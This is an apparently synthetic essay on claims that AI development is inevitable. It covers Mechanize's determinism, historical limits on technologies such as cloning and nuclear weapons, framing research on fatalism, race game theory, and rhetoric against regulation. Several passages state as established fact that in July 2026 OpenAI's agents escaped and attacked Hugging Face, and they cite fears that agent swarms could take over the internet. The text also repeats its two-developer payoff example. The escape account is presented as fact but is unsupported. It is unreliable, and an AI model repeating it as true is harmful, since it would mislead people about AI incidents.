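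In an April 2022 post announcing a strategy of "death with dignity", Eliezer Yudkowsky put humanity's chance of surviving AI close to zero, about as bleak a forecast as anyone has made. But he urged his readers to keep working to raise that chance.

In *The inevitability fetish*, the political theorist Jodi Dean argues that people who say nobody can stop AI often slide into saying that nobody should, and then that everyone should build it as fast as possible. Dean compares this with death, which hardly anyone tries to hasten just because it is inescapable.

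The claim that AI cannot be stopped is also ambiguous, because "AI" can mean today's chatbots or superintelligence. Chatbots may be here to stay, since nobody can recall the models that people have already downloaded. A reader who commented on Dean's essay made this point, adding that one person had created OpenClaw, an AI agent that became famous in early 2026. But only a few companies can afford the chips and electricity to train a model far beyond today's best, so it may still be possible to stop superintelligence.

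### Mechanize's argument

The strongest recent case for inevitability comes from the founders of Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate the entire economy. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare humanity to a stream that will reach the valley floor whatever barriers people put in its way. They think physical constraints and economic incentives have already determined roughly which technologies people will develop, and in what order.

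People who argue that AI cannot be stopped begin with the history of invention. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the process that still produces the world's aluminium. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain ran their first jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones. The sociologist Robert Merton concluded that multiple discovery is the normal pattern in science, and that it is discoveries made only once that need explaining.

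Barnett and colleagues think AI follows this pattern. They estimate from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

Their economic argument uses cleaning as an example. A better vacuum cleaner helps a person clean faster, but that person still has to be in the room. A company with robots could clean a thousand rooms at once without employing anyone. They expect machines that replace workers to outcompete machines that assist them in virtually every job, and countries that refuse AI to fall far behind.

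They then consider past attempts at restraint. They argue that the United States could hold back nuclear power because coal and gas do the same job at a similar price. Nuclear weapons have no such substitute, and many countries built them despite international efforts to limit their spread. Catholic monarchs censored the printing press, but Protestantism grew anyway. Britain banned exports of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, and smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the American government classified strong encryption as a munition, but its controls collapsed within five years as the software spread online.

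They conclude from these cases that nobody can prevent a technology that offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages. They accept that governments may be able to delay it or regulate its use.

The history of invention is good evidence for the second of the four claims. If Bell had never worked on the telephone, someone else would have invented it, and if Anthropic closed, its competitors would carry on. This history is much weaker evidence for the third claim, because no government was trying to prevent the telephone. Simultaneous discoveries show how quickly inventors succeed when they are free to try. Histories of invention also leave out most of the things that people could have developed but didn't, which makes development look more certain than it was.

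The examples of failed restraint have a similar weakness, because in each one the rulers valued the technology and were trying to control other people's access to it. The monarchs wanted presses that printed approved books, Britain wanted to keep its machinery to itself, and the American government wanted strong encryption for its own agencies. None of these cases shows what happens when the leading powers agree that nobody should have a technology.

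The economic argument is harder to answer. Companies do want to cut labour costs, and if one country forbids them to, companies elsewhere gain an advantage. But the argument assumes that owners can control their AI systems. A system that might act against its owner is a doubtful commercial or military advantage, and the essay never mentions this danger. The argument may show that people will automate office work, but not that they'll build superintelligence they believe to be lethal.

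Most of the essay's advice depends on a separate section, which argues that full automation is desirable because it would bring abundance and medical cures. Without that section, a reader who accepted the forecast would have no reason to hurry. The blogger Keller, who accepts much of technological determinism, complains in *Water Above the Ocean* that the section consists of a paragraph and a half of possibilities with no evidence. The essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs at Mechanize.

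### Replies to Mechanize

Luke Drago, co-founder of the AI company Workshop Labs, published a rebuttal titled *Technocalvinism* on the Cosmos Institute's blog. The title refers to the Calvinist belief that God has already decided who will be saved. Drago thinks people have steered technology before and offers renewable energy as a model. Governments that worried about coal paid for alternatives until some became cheap, rather than asking everyone to live without electricity. Drago wants companies to take the same approach by building AI that keeps people useful.

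The comparison works only if AI that assists people can compete with AI that replaces them. Solar panels produce the same electricity as a coal plant, so customers lose nothing by switching. If Mechanize is right about the thousand rooms, customers of a company that keeps its cleaners will pay more. Governments could cover the difference, but they would have to keep doing so.

*Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, a series of LessWrong posts by an AI safety researcher, raises a different objection. Kulveit admits that humanity is not well coordinated now, but says its ability to coordinate can change, and that a civilisation with intentions of its own could choose its route through the possible technologies. This is a fair reply to anyone who infers from the failures of sixteenth-century monarchs that twenty-first-century governments must fail too, since the monarchs had no satellites or international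 inspectors. But Kulveit's hope that coordination will keep improving is a forecast, and the last few years have given it limited support.

*Human agency at stake*, a later essay on LessWrong, accepts that automation is inevitable but denies that this is what limits human agency. On this view, people who have given up hope of preventing automation still have a lot to argue about.

### What happened to technologies that people tried to restrain

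Human cloning is the hardest case for Mechanize's argument. After Scottish scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, many governments responded by banning the cloning of babies. Nobody has since produced credible evidence of a cloned child. Technical difficulty doesn't fully explain this, because Chinese scientists announced the birth of cloned monkeys in 2018.

Barnett and colleagues call cloning an apparently genuine counterexample, but reply that it offers no quick advantage. A country that had cloned its best physicists in 2000 would still be waiting for most of them to finish their doctorates. This is a good reason to think AI will be harder to restrain than cloning. But it means that restraint depends on what a technology offers and how soon, which is a weaker claim than saying the future "has already been fixed".

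The history of nuclear weapons supports both sides of the argument over whether a technology can be stopped. Nobody prevented the first bomb, and the Soviet Union tested its own four years later. But in 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons during the 1970s, and today nine do. Some countries that could have had an overwhelming military advantage over their neighbours decided to go without it. Sweden gave up its programme, and South Africa dismantled the bombs it had built. The world's stockpile has also fallen, from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000. Treaties, American promises to defend allies, and the difficulty of obtaining suitable uranium or plutonium all helped limit the number of nuclear weapons and the countries that have them.

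The history of biological weapons is less encouraging. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning them and then secretly ran an enormous programme. The convention did not provide for inspections, and inspectors would have had trouble finding the programme anyway, because a laboratory that grows anthrax looks much like one that makes vaccines.

People also abandon or limit technologies without an international treaty. Concorde carried passengers across the Atlantic faster in 1980 than any airliner does today, but it was noisy and expensive, and nobody has replaced it. According to an article in the magazine Stuff, smartphones and social media seemed an inevitable part of teenage life until American school districts began to ban phones. The bans didn't stop companies from making smartphones, but they showed that people can still decide where children use a technology that is already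 everywhere.

Training the largest AI models takes huge data centres and chips that very few companies can make, which makes restraint easier because inspectors would know where to look. Other features of AI make restraint harder. People can copy a trained model in a way that they can't copy a bomb, the benefits of AI arrive at once, and it has no obvious substitute. It's reasonable to predict that governments won't stop AI development altogether, but the record doesn't show that they couldn't stop its most dangerous forms, or that delaying those forms would be pointless.

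### Technological determinism

Mechanize's essay belongs to a long tradition of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to it. Karl Marx wrote in 1847 that the hand-mill produced a society of feudal lords and the steam-mill a society of industrial capitalists. In 1967 the economist Robert Heilbroner defended a more cautious version and, like Mechanize, cited simultaneous inventions as evidence.

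The view combines a claim about the order in which inventions appear with a claim about their effects on society, and a person can accept either alone. Keller defends a mild form of the claim about society. Growing rice requires irrigation, which somebody has to fund and control, so you can infer something about a country's government from its main crop. Few historians would object to that, but they do object to the stronger claim that you can infer everything about the government from the crop.

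After the Second World War, American engineers had two ways of automating machine tools. One recorded a skilled machinist's movements and played them back. The other, numerical control, let engineers write the instructions in an office. The historian David Noble argued that managers and the Air Force preferred numerical control partly because it took power from machinists. Both methods worked, which counts against the idea that a problem usually has only one efficient solution, though a determinist can reply that numerical control was better at making complicated aircraft parts.

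Other critics object to the way people use the word "technology". Schneider's *Shells and peripherals* quotes a 2010 essay by the historian Leo Marx: "Technology, as such, makes nothing happen." Marx thought people had come to treat an abstract noun as though it could act, which relieved citizens of the burden of making decisions. The sentence "AI is coming for your job", for example, leaves out the employer, who has to decide to replace the worker.

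Thomas Hughes, who studied the history of electric power, thought a technological system gains momentum as it acquires factories, trained staff, customers and favorable laws. People can redirect a young system fairly easily, but this gets harder as the system ages. If Hughes was right, inevitability is a matter of degree and grows with investment. That is a reason to act early, though fatalists treat growing investment as a reason not to act at all.

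Determinism, the belief that technology's effects are inevitable, is common among both critics and promoters of AI. *Resisting Deterministic Thinking* describes how venture capitalists and even the National Science Foundation reward inventors for it, and says that critics of technology often make the same mistake. A professor who says AI will destroy the university and a salesman who says AI will transform it both leave little room for choice.

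Dean suspects that AI executives talk like determinists but really believe that people who can gain wealth and power always will. That belief is closer to their usual argument than "technology has its own logic" is, since they mostly say that someone else will build AI if they don't. This is a claim about rivals, and whether it is true depends partly on what those rivals believe about each other.

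### What AI executives write

*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) examined how common such language is among powerful people by analysing 14 book chapters, opinion articles and blog posts from 2017 to 2025. Seven executives and investors, including Altman, Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google and the investor Marc Andreessen, wrote two each. Pérez-Urbina labelled passages that expressed excessive trust in technology and passages that questioned it, and gave double weight to the kinds considered most forceful. Each text's score was the weighted number of trusting passages minus the weighted number of questioning ones, per 1,000 words.

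Scores averaged about 13 and ranged from roughly −23 to 55. Amodei's 2023 text was the most critical. Pichai's score rose from −6 in 2020 to 29 in 2025. Altman's two texts, both from 2024, scored about 10 and 55, so the occasion may matter as much as the writer's convictions. Five of the seven writers scored higher in their later text, but two texts per writer are too few to establish a trend.

In ten of the 14 texts, the writer promised a much better or even utopian future and presented technology as the driver of progress. Pérez-Urbina describes this as a combination of utopia and inevitability, but the second theme covers passages that call technology the "essential, primary, or inevitable" driver. Someone can think vaccines were essential to longer lives without thinking they were inevitable. So at most ten of the texts combined utopia with inevitability.

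The scoring also adds points for excessive trust when a writer refutes an objection to AI, even if the objection was a bad one. Pérez-Urbina acknowledges that the choice of weights is subjective and that he wants readers to challenge the doctrine, which the paper compares to a contagious disease. Other researchers might label the same passages differently. The study didn't measure how the texts affect readers.

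*AI as “Unstoppable” and Other Inevitability Narratives in Tech* (Tacheva, Appedu and Wright, 2024) examines a wider range of sources, with more than 1,200 items including company statements, policy briefs, academic papers and media stories. It uses discourse analysis, literary criticism and quantitative methods. The paper reports that both supporters and critics describe AI as unstoppable, and that such talk limits what people can imagine. It traces such talk to the belief in linear progress that accompanied European colonisation of the Americas.

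In their short paper, Tacheva and colleagues don't explain how they chose the items or report how many described AI as unstoppable, so readers can't judge how common the phrase is. They also write as campaigners, sympathising with a movement to abolish AI and ending with a call to act now. Their reading may still be right, but abolitionists have as strong an interest in denying that AI is inevitable as Mechanize has in asserting it.

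### When a proposal sounds like a fact

Parents can accept or reject a company's plan to put AI into every school. If the company says that AI in schools is inevitable, parents who object seem to be resisting something no one can stop. In *The sound of inevitability*, the software engineer Tom Renner calls this way of arguing "inevitabilism", a word he borrows from Shoshana Zuboff. He says it shifts the discussion from whether people want a given future to how they will adapt to it.

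One of his examples is former IBM head Ginni Rometty's remark that AI won't replace humans, but people who use it will replace those who don't. The remark assumes that employers will make the choice and that workers can only respond, though it sounds like career advice. Another example, Andrew Ng's comparison of AI to electricity, fits less well. Electricity spread nearly everywhere, but governments decided who owned the grid, how much electricity cost and how safe the wiring had to be.

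Dean adds that the claim can help make itself true, much as the promises van Lente describes did. Investors who think AI is certain to succeed pay for the data centres its success depends on. This effect was probably stronger before AI companies had much revenue to show investors.

Governments may also be susceptible to the claim that AI cannot be stopped. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) argues that deterministic stories about AI's risks narrow what officials think they can do. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* similarly argues that the constant promise of artificial general intelligence makes the industry's present course look inevitable and essential to American dominance. *Resisting, Refusing, Reclaiming, Reimagining* collects challenges to such stories and notes that people use those stories to argue for adopting AI now and for preparing for AI that doesn't yet exist.

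These critics are right that a forecast can hide the fact that people are making a choice. But sellers' motives don't show whether this forecast is true, just as they don't show whether warnings of doom are true. To show that people can stop AI, critics need evidence about treaties, chips and inspectors as well as about language.

### Whether inevitability claims make people give up

Many of these writers assume that people become passive when they hear that AI is inevitable. No published experiment seems to have tested this by giving people messages that differ only in whether they call AI inevitable. The closest AI experiment was part of a nationally representative American survey. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) found that people supported AI more after reading about "social progress" than after reading about a "Pandora's box". Opening Pandora's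 box suggests something frightening as well as irreversible, so the comparison can't separate the effect of irreversibility from the effect of fear.

Psychologists have studied how people respond to changes they can't prevent. According to one theory, people rationalise such changes by finding reasons to like them. According to another, people resist threats to their freedom and value the threatened freedom more. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, suspected that people's response depended on whether the change was certain.

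In one experiment, 76 undergraduates read that experts favoured lower speed limits in cities. Some also read that a law to lower the limits would definitely take effect. Others read that it would take effect if most officials voted for it, which they probably would. Compared with students who read nothing about a law, those told it was certain were more favourable to lower limits. Those told it was probable were less favourable, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Both effects came from students who drove often.

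In a second experiment, 258 Americans read about a ban on using mobile phones while driving, either in the United States or in India. Those who thought an American ban was certain cared less about using a phone at the wheel, while those who thought it was only likely cared more, even if they had read that officials were quite unlikely to reject it. The Indian ban had neither effect.

If people respond to AI in the same way, they may start to see its good side when told it is certain to take over their work, but resist when told it almost certainly will. Even a small chance of stopping it would then make a large difference to how they respond, which would help to explain why a single victory, such as the defeat of Meta's data centre at Zeewolde, matters so much to campaigners.

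The experiments were small, and some of the results were only just statistically significant. They also may not apply to AI. A law can make a speed limit certain, but an executive who calls AI certain is only making a prediction, and listeners may not believe it. AI also offers people things they want, which a speed limit mostly doesn't.

In an earlier experiment, people rationalised an outcome that was still uncertain. Before the 2000 American presidential election, Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour grapes, sweet lemons, and the anticipatory rationalization of the status quo*, gave 288 people different impressions of how likely George W. Bush and Al Gore were to win. People with a stake in the outcome found a victory more desirable when it seemed more likely. They may not have rebelled because a new president doesn't restrict anyone's freedom as directly as a phone ban. AI could resemble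 either case, depending on whether a listener thinks of gaining a new tool or losing a job.

Later field research suggests that people adjust most when a change takes effect. *Inaugurating Rationalization* (Laurin, 2018) found, for example, that San Franciscans rationalised a ban on plastic water bottles more once it came into force. Opinion about AI has not obviously followed this pattern. British attitudes to AI grew more negative between 2023 and 2026, while chatbots became part of daily life. Rationalisation may have kept attitudes from becoming even more negative, but the spread of AI clearly hasn't been enough to make people accept it.

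Polls provide little evidence about fatalism. Some of the Americans who think AI is developing too fast may be ready to protest, while others may have given up. To tell them apart, a pollster would have to ask whether they think governments could slow AI down and whether they think their own actions would help.

Some fatalism is realistic for an individual. One letter from a truck driver will almost certainly not change American policy, and the driver could spend the time on paid work. A single vote almost certainly won't change policy either, but many votes together can change a government. Fatalism becomes a mistake when people conclude that because each of them has little influence, they have none together.

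### FrameWorks' research on human involvement

The best-known attempt to find language that gives people a sense of control comes from the FrameWorks Institute, an American non-profit that advises campaigners on wording. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (March 2026) recommends defining AI as a computer process that finds patterns in data, saying that it isn't conscious, and describing the people involved at every stage. The methods supplement, dated May, explains how the institute tested these and other messages.

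FrameWorks surveyed 7,867 American adults in three waves between July 2022 and March 2023. It randomly assigned them to read one of several short messages or to go straight to the questions. It also interviewed 100 people, half in December 2022 and half in August 2024, and held six focus groups totaling 36 people in August 2023.

Two messages in the last wave explained that people choose and clean the data, design and adjust the system, check the results and put them to use. One also said that these people's biases affect the results. Compared with people who read nothing, readers of the two messages agreed about 4% and 6% less with the idea that AI doesn't need humans. One of these reductions was significant only by the looser standard that FrameWorks Institute calls marginal.

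Even this modest result is uncertain. The last wave tested 14 messages against at least five sets of questions, so chance alone could easily produce three or four significant differences. The supplement describes no correction for this. The control group read nothing, so any text about AI might have had some of the same effect.

Believing that AI needs humans is also different from believing that the public can control it. A nuclear missile needs humans to build and maintain it, but that doesn't give the people it's aimed at any control over it. FrameWorks did ask about collective efficacy, which is important in research on fear appeals, using statements such as "I am optimistic that we, as a society, can reduce bias in AI." The supplement lists the questions but gives no results for them.

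All the survey messages were about AI in general or about bias and who benefits from it. None called AI inevitable or denied that it was. FrameWorks still advises against describing AI as an unstoppable force. Its August guide for campaigners, *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026), states flatly that distinguishing AI from human intelligence "reduces fatalism and fear".

That claim rests largely on the focus groups and interviews. People who had argued that AI thinks for itself and might one day take over seemed reassured when they learned that it has no consciousness, and began to talk about it as something humans could control. Such conversations help show how people reason, but there was no comparison group, and participants may have picked up what the researchers hoped to hear. Nobody measured whether participants felt less fatalistic a week later or did anything as a result.

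The August guide also tells campaigners not to use metaphors implying that AI "thinks", "decides" or "knows". Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They had 718 Americans read seven or eight pages about chatbots or recommendation systems. Some versions described the systems in human terms, for instance by mentioning how models "think", and others avoided such language.

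The difference in wording had no substantial effect on readers' views, including whether humans might lose control of AI. Another 97 people read articles warning of catastrophe, and their views changed considerably. An article's claims seem to affect readers' views more than its verbs do, at least after one sitting. Hou and colleagues allow that years of exposure might have an effect. Petersen and Almor's *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, however, found that describing AI as an agent affected how readers assigned responsibility.

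### Is AI just pattern-finding?

The FrameWorks Institute defines AI as a computer process for identifying patterns in large amounts of data. The August version of the definition adds that AI uses the patterns to make predictions or support decisions. This is a good description of software that insurers use to identify patients who may need extra care, or that police use to decide where to send patrols. These are the systems FrameWorks most wants the public to notice. In such cases, officials really can choose different data or stop using the software.

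The definition of AI in FrameWorks' August guide is incomplete as an account of the autonomous systems of 2026. Advanced models do get their abilities from patterns in data, but knowing this doesn't tell readers what harm the models can do. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped and attacked Hugging Face, acting on their own rather than supporting anyone's decision. FrameWorks published the guide after the attack, but the definition gives readers no hint that AI can do such things.

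Reassuring people that AI is not conscious has a related fault, because an AI system, like a faulty thermostat, can do harm without being aware of anything. People who fear a takeover because they imagine a conscious machine are afraid for a bad reason, but correcting it doesn't answer the better reasons for that fear. FrameWorks Institute treats their relief as the correction of a misconception, but its research shows only that they felt relieved.

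In its defence, FrameWorks says the definition isn't exhaustive and that campaigners can add complexity later. It also tested the definition before most people had heard of AI agents. But people told that AI only finds patterns may feel misled when they read about the next escape, and may then trust campaigners less about everything else.

The message about human involvement needs a similar qualification. People at OpenAI were responsible for the agents because they had designed and trained them, but they didn't control the agents during the attack. It would be more accurate to tell listeners that people decide whether to build and release these systems but can't always control what the systems do afterwards. This message would still contradict the claim that AI develops by itself, and it would give listeners a reason to care about the decisions made before release. FrameWorks' surveys didn't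 test such a message.

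## The language of an AI race

AI executives who call AI inevitable mostly mean that someone else will build it if they don't. This is race framing, which describes AI development as a contest that one country or company must win. Rivals also hear this language and can change their plans in response.

### "If we don't build it, they will"

The pressure between companies is commercial. Suppose a company spends six extra months testing a model. Its competitors release theirs, win the customers, and use the revenue to buy chips and hire away its best researchers. By the time the company releases its model, the model is no longer the best, and the company has less money, including for safety work. Managers who expect this will skip the extra tests, even if they and all their competitors would prefer a slower industry.

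The fear between countries is about power. In 2017 Vladimir Putin said that the leader in AI would "become the ruler of the world", and China announced that it aimed to lead by 2030. By 2019, more than a dozen governments had national AI initiatives, according to *Killer Apps* (2019), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Companies can point to this foreign competition when their own government considers slowing them down.

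The best argument for taking rivals seriously starts from the fact that no company or country can stop AI by stopping its own work. If one developer drops out, those who remain will build the most powerful systems, and they may be worse. Anthropic describes a future in which the United States fails to keep computing power from China, Chinese companies overtake American ones, and the best models enable "automated repression at scale". This warning serves Anthropic's interests because it sells American models, but a reader who distrusts American companies could still find that future worse than the present. Rivals also sometimes break agreements, as the Soviet Union did with the ban on biological weapons.

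People also overestimate their rivals. Many of the physicists who built the first atomic bomb feared that Germany would build one first. By late 1944 American investigators had found that Germany was not close to having a bomb, but the work continued, and almost no one except Joseph Rotblat left. In 1960 John F. Kennedy campaigned on the claim that there was a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. Satellite photographs soon showed that the Soviets had only a handful of long-range missiles, but the United States went on to build about a thousand new ones.

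### Two developers

A small example shows when talk about a rival can matter. Two developers each choose whether to slow down for safety or race, without knowing what the other will do. The numbers measure how good each outcome is for a developer, counting everything it cares about.

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer slows | 4 | 0 |
| Developer races | 3 or 5 | 2 |

Suppose first that racing against a rival that slows is worth 3. If *p* is the chance that the rival slows, slowing is worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Slowing is therefore better only when 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, so *p* must be above two-thirds.

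Suppose two AI developers must each choose whether to slow down or race. Each gets 4 points if both slow and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. When each thinks there is an 80% chance that the other will slow, slowing has an expected value of 3.2 and racing 2.8, so both slow and get 4. Suppose a minister then announces that the other side will never slow, and each developer's estimate falls to 50%. Slowing is now worth 2 and racing 2.5, so both race and get only 2. Each takes the other's behaviour as proof that the minister was right, although the technology and its dangers have not changed. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each player would cooperate if sufficiently sure that the other would too.

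If racing against a slow rival is worth 5, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and what the minister said makes no difference. Racing is worth 2 + 3*p* and slowing is worth 4*p*, so racing is better whatever the probability *p* that the rival slows. Even a developer certain that its rival would slow would race, to get 5 instead of 4. Both therefore race and get 2, although both would have preferred 4, and no reassurance can change that.

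A law could help by changing the payoffs. A penalty of 2.5 for racing would reduce the 5 to 2.5 and the 2 to −0.5. Slowing would then be better whatever the rival did. This is one reason companies that say they want to slow down may ask a government to make them.

The two games divide at a payoff of 4. As the payoff rises towards that point, a developer needs more confidence that its rival will slow. At 3.5, it must be more than 80% sure. Talk can also affect what developers think the prize is worth. In September 2026 President Trump said that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). A developer who believes this may come to value the prize at 5 instead of 3.

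### Which case fits AI

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses the second model. That model is probably right for ordinary products. A company that releases a better coding assistant while its competitor waits wins customers, and the release is unlikely to threaten the company's own survival.

Superintelligence may be different, because its value to the winner depends on whether the winner can control it. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, compared the coming "intelligence explosion", in which AI would rapidly improve itself, to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, and said that people must coordinate to slow the race to survive. For someone with Gao's beliefs, winning is worth little or nothing, so the problem is one of assurance. For someone who thinks the danger is imaginary, winning may be worth far more than 5. One such developer is enough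 to start a race, because it will race whatever the others do, and a frightened rival who knows this will race too. Persuading that developer that the danger is real could do more good than reassuring everyone else.

The value of winning also depends on how long a lead lasts. The law professor Gilad Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. If rivals can catch up in a year, winning is worth less than the language of victory suggests, and being behind is less of a disaster.

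Abiri's figures date from before AI began to do much of the work of building its successors. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that this is now making progress drastically faster. A lead of a few months could then grow instead of shrinking, which would raise the prize towards 5. But faster progress is also one of Amodei's two reasons for fearing that companies will lose control of what they build. That risk lowers the prize, and no one can calculate the net effect.

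It is also unclear whether China is running the same race. In *China's AI Strategy*, the Chinese scholar Di Dongsheng says that Americans pursue "the singularity", the moment when machines surpass people, and fear that China will reach it first. Di says China prefers specialised systems that bring practical returns. If that accurately describes Chinese policy, Americans who speak of a Chinese sprint to superintelligence may be repeating the mistake of the missile gap. But Di also wants China to use subsidies and diplomatic pressure to spread its AI abroad, which amounts to a race for customers and influence, and a government with those aims could later decide to pursue superintelligence too.

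Real developers have some advantages over the two in the example. They make many decisions instead of one, so a company can slow a little, see whether its competitors follow, and speed up again if they don't. They can also let inspectors in, which gives a rival better reason to trust them than a promise would.

### What race talk may do

Researchers worried about race talk well before today's systems existed. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguish the dangers of describing AI as a race from those of an actual race. They say the dangers include cutting corners on safety and governance and a higher risk of conflict. They also look for ways to encourage developers to work together by describing the rush to build powerful AI differently.

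Describing AI development as a race could do harm by itself. If Chinese officials hear American politicians say that the United States must win, they have less reason to expect American restraint. They may then speed up, which the politicians can cite as evidence of a race. This could happen even if everyone involved is honest and correct about the technology.

But the paper is a five-page argument, and later writers have sometimes been more confident. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) cites it and says that the race, "whether a mere narrative or a harsh reality", makes technical precautions less likely. This may well be true, but showing it would require comparing how developers behave when they hear race language with how they behave when they don't.

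The usual reply is that the competition is real whatever anyone calls it. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh accept much of this, saying that the rhetoric reflects "real shifts in strategy" as research groups compete for scarce talent and China sets out its ambitions. CNAS's *The Algorithms of August* (2018) predicted an arms race, but expected many races among many countries instead of a contest between two, because AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than battleships. Companies would still compete for customers if politicians stopped using the word "race".

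That reply is right about commerce, but it covers only part of the question. Competition is also real in an assurance game, yet the players' beliefs about each other still determine the outcome. Anyone who argues that slowing is hopeless because competition is real also needs to show that the prize is above 4.

Experiments on the public can test the narrower question of whether race talk changes what voters want. In 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults. They asked whether the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, and whether it should cooperate with China to avoid an arms race, even if it had to give up some advantages. Before answering, some people read a text about staying ahead, some about the risk of war and some about common humanity. Those who read about the risk of war agreed more with cooperation than with investment.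 Across the whole sample, answers to the two questions were almost unrelated, so many people evidently saw no conflict between competing with China and making agreements with it. The survey is eight years old, and AI has since become much more powerful and familiar.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed people in several countries about their support for different features of AI regulation. People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international rules to national ones. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference. The survey didn't test whether talk of an AI race contributed to this difference. Such talk may have made people in the two leading countries wary of shared rules, or people in powerful countries may expect their own government to get more of what it wants by acting alone. In every country, people who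 thought AI was riskier more strongly supported putting safety ahead of innovation.

### Race language against regulation

Abiri calls the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race "Regulation Sacrifice". In this view, each month of extra speed does more for national security than any reduction in risk that oversight could achieve, so the country should win first and write the rules afterwards from a position of strength.

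American politicians have explicitly described AI development as a race with China. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz announced a hearing called "Winning the AI Race" and said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Representative Gary Palmer told another hearing, "we are in an arms race with China for artificial intelligence." When President Trump cancelled his predecessor's order on AI, he described its requirements as a threat to American technological leadership. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Claims Overregulation Will Allow China To Beat US* (2025) reports that he used the same argument against state laws in November 2025, warning that China could "easily catch" the United States if the US had 50 sets of rules instead of one.

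AI companies also use the language of a race. OpenAI told the US government in March 2025 that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030", and that state rules might undermine national security. Google asked the federal government to override state laws on the most advanced models. Some examples are awkward for people who now want to slow down, such as Amodei's 2023 statement to Congress that a pause in American development would hand power to "adversaries who do not share our values".

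Chinese leaders describe AI in similar terms. In 2018 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China should occupy "the high ground" in critical AI technologies. In 2023 Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the United Nations, accused "a certain developed country" of seeking "technological hegemony". The computer scientist Gao Wen called AI a "strategic commanding height for competition among major powers".

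China's rules on generative AI, published in July 2023, dropped a general licensing requirement from the draft. Abiri treats this as a milder form of the same sacrifice. The comparison is weaker because the final rules still required security assessments and loyalty to "core socialist values", which no American company has to demonstrate. Abiri admits that evidence about motives in Beijing is circumstantial, since officials there don't hold open hearings.

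Abiri mainly argues that the sacrifice fails even as a security policy. It makes sense only if deregulation produces a lasting lead, if safety rules slow companies down considerably, and if getting ahead without those rules makes a country safer. Abiri disputes all three. Leads have been short, as the 13-month figure suggests. Clear rules can reduce uncertainty for investors, and environmental standards helped create car makers such as Tesla and BYD. Without safety checks on powerful models, people who want to build biological weapons would get help more easily.

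The analogy with cars is the weakest of these points. Environmental standards created demand for cleaner cars, whereas safety testing an AI model may only delay the model. The point about weapons is much stronger, because a model that helps a terrorist is dangerous whichever country built it.

It is harder to show that race language prevents regulation. Politicians who already oppose a rule may cite China because doing so makes their objection sound patriotic. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) notes that Congress has long been reluctant to regulate technology companies and has repeatedly failed to pass a bipartisan bill on children's online safety, an issue that has little to do with China. The race argument also sometimes fails. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which supporters said was needed to keep China from winning,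 but the ban never became law. In September 2025 California enacted a law requiring AI developers to disclose more about safety.

### The July letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking for help to slow the race. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatures that day, and Willison (2026) counted 1,324 a few days later. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

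Employees at several AI companies signed a call for an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes these as tools for slowing down if it ever becomes necessary. CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) says, less accurately, that the signatories urged the government to slow development down, though they could want such tools without wanting a slowdown.

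The signatories said that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure." In the terms of the example, they were saying that they expected to get the 0. They began their argument for rules that would bind everyone with the claim "if we don't build it, they will," which usually concludes an argument for building.

### Amodei's plan and the replies

On 12 September, four days after Jacob Coxon's resignation, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He cited AI's growing role in building AI and the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet.

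The plan has three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law made agreement difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. The evaluators would make it easier for companies to trust each other, as an assurance game requires. Legal limits would be needed if companies still gained more by racing than by cooperating.

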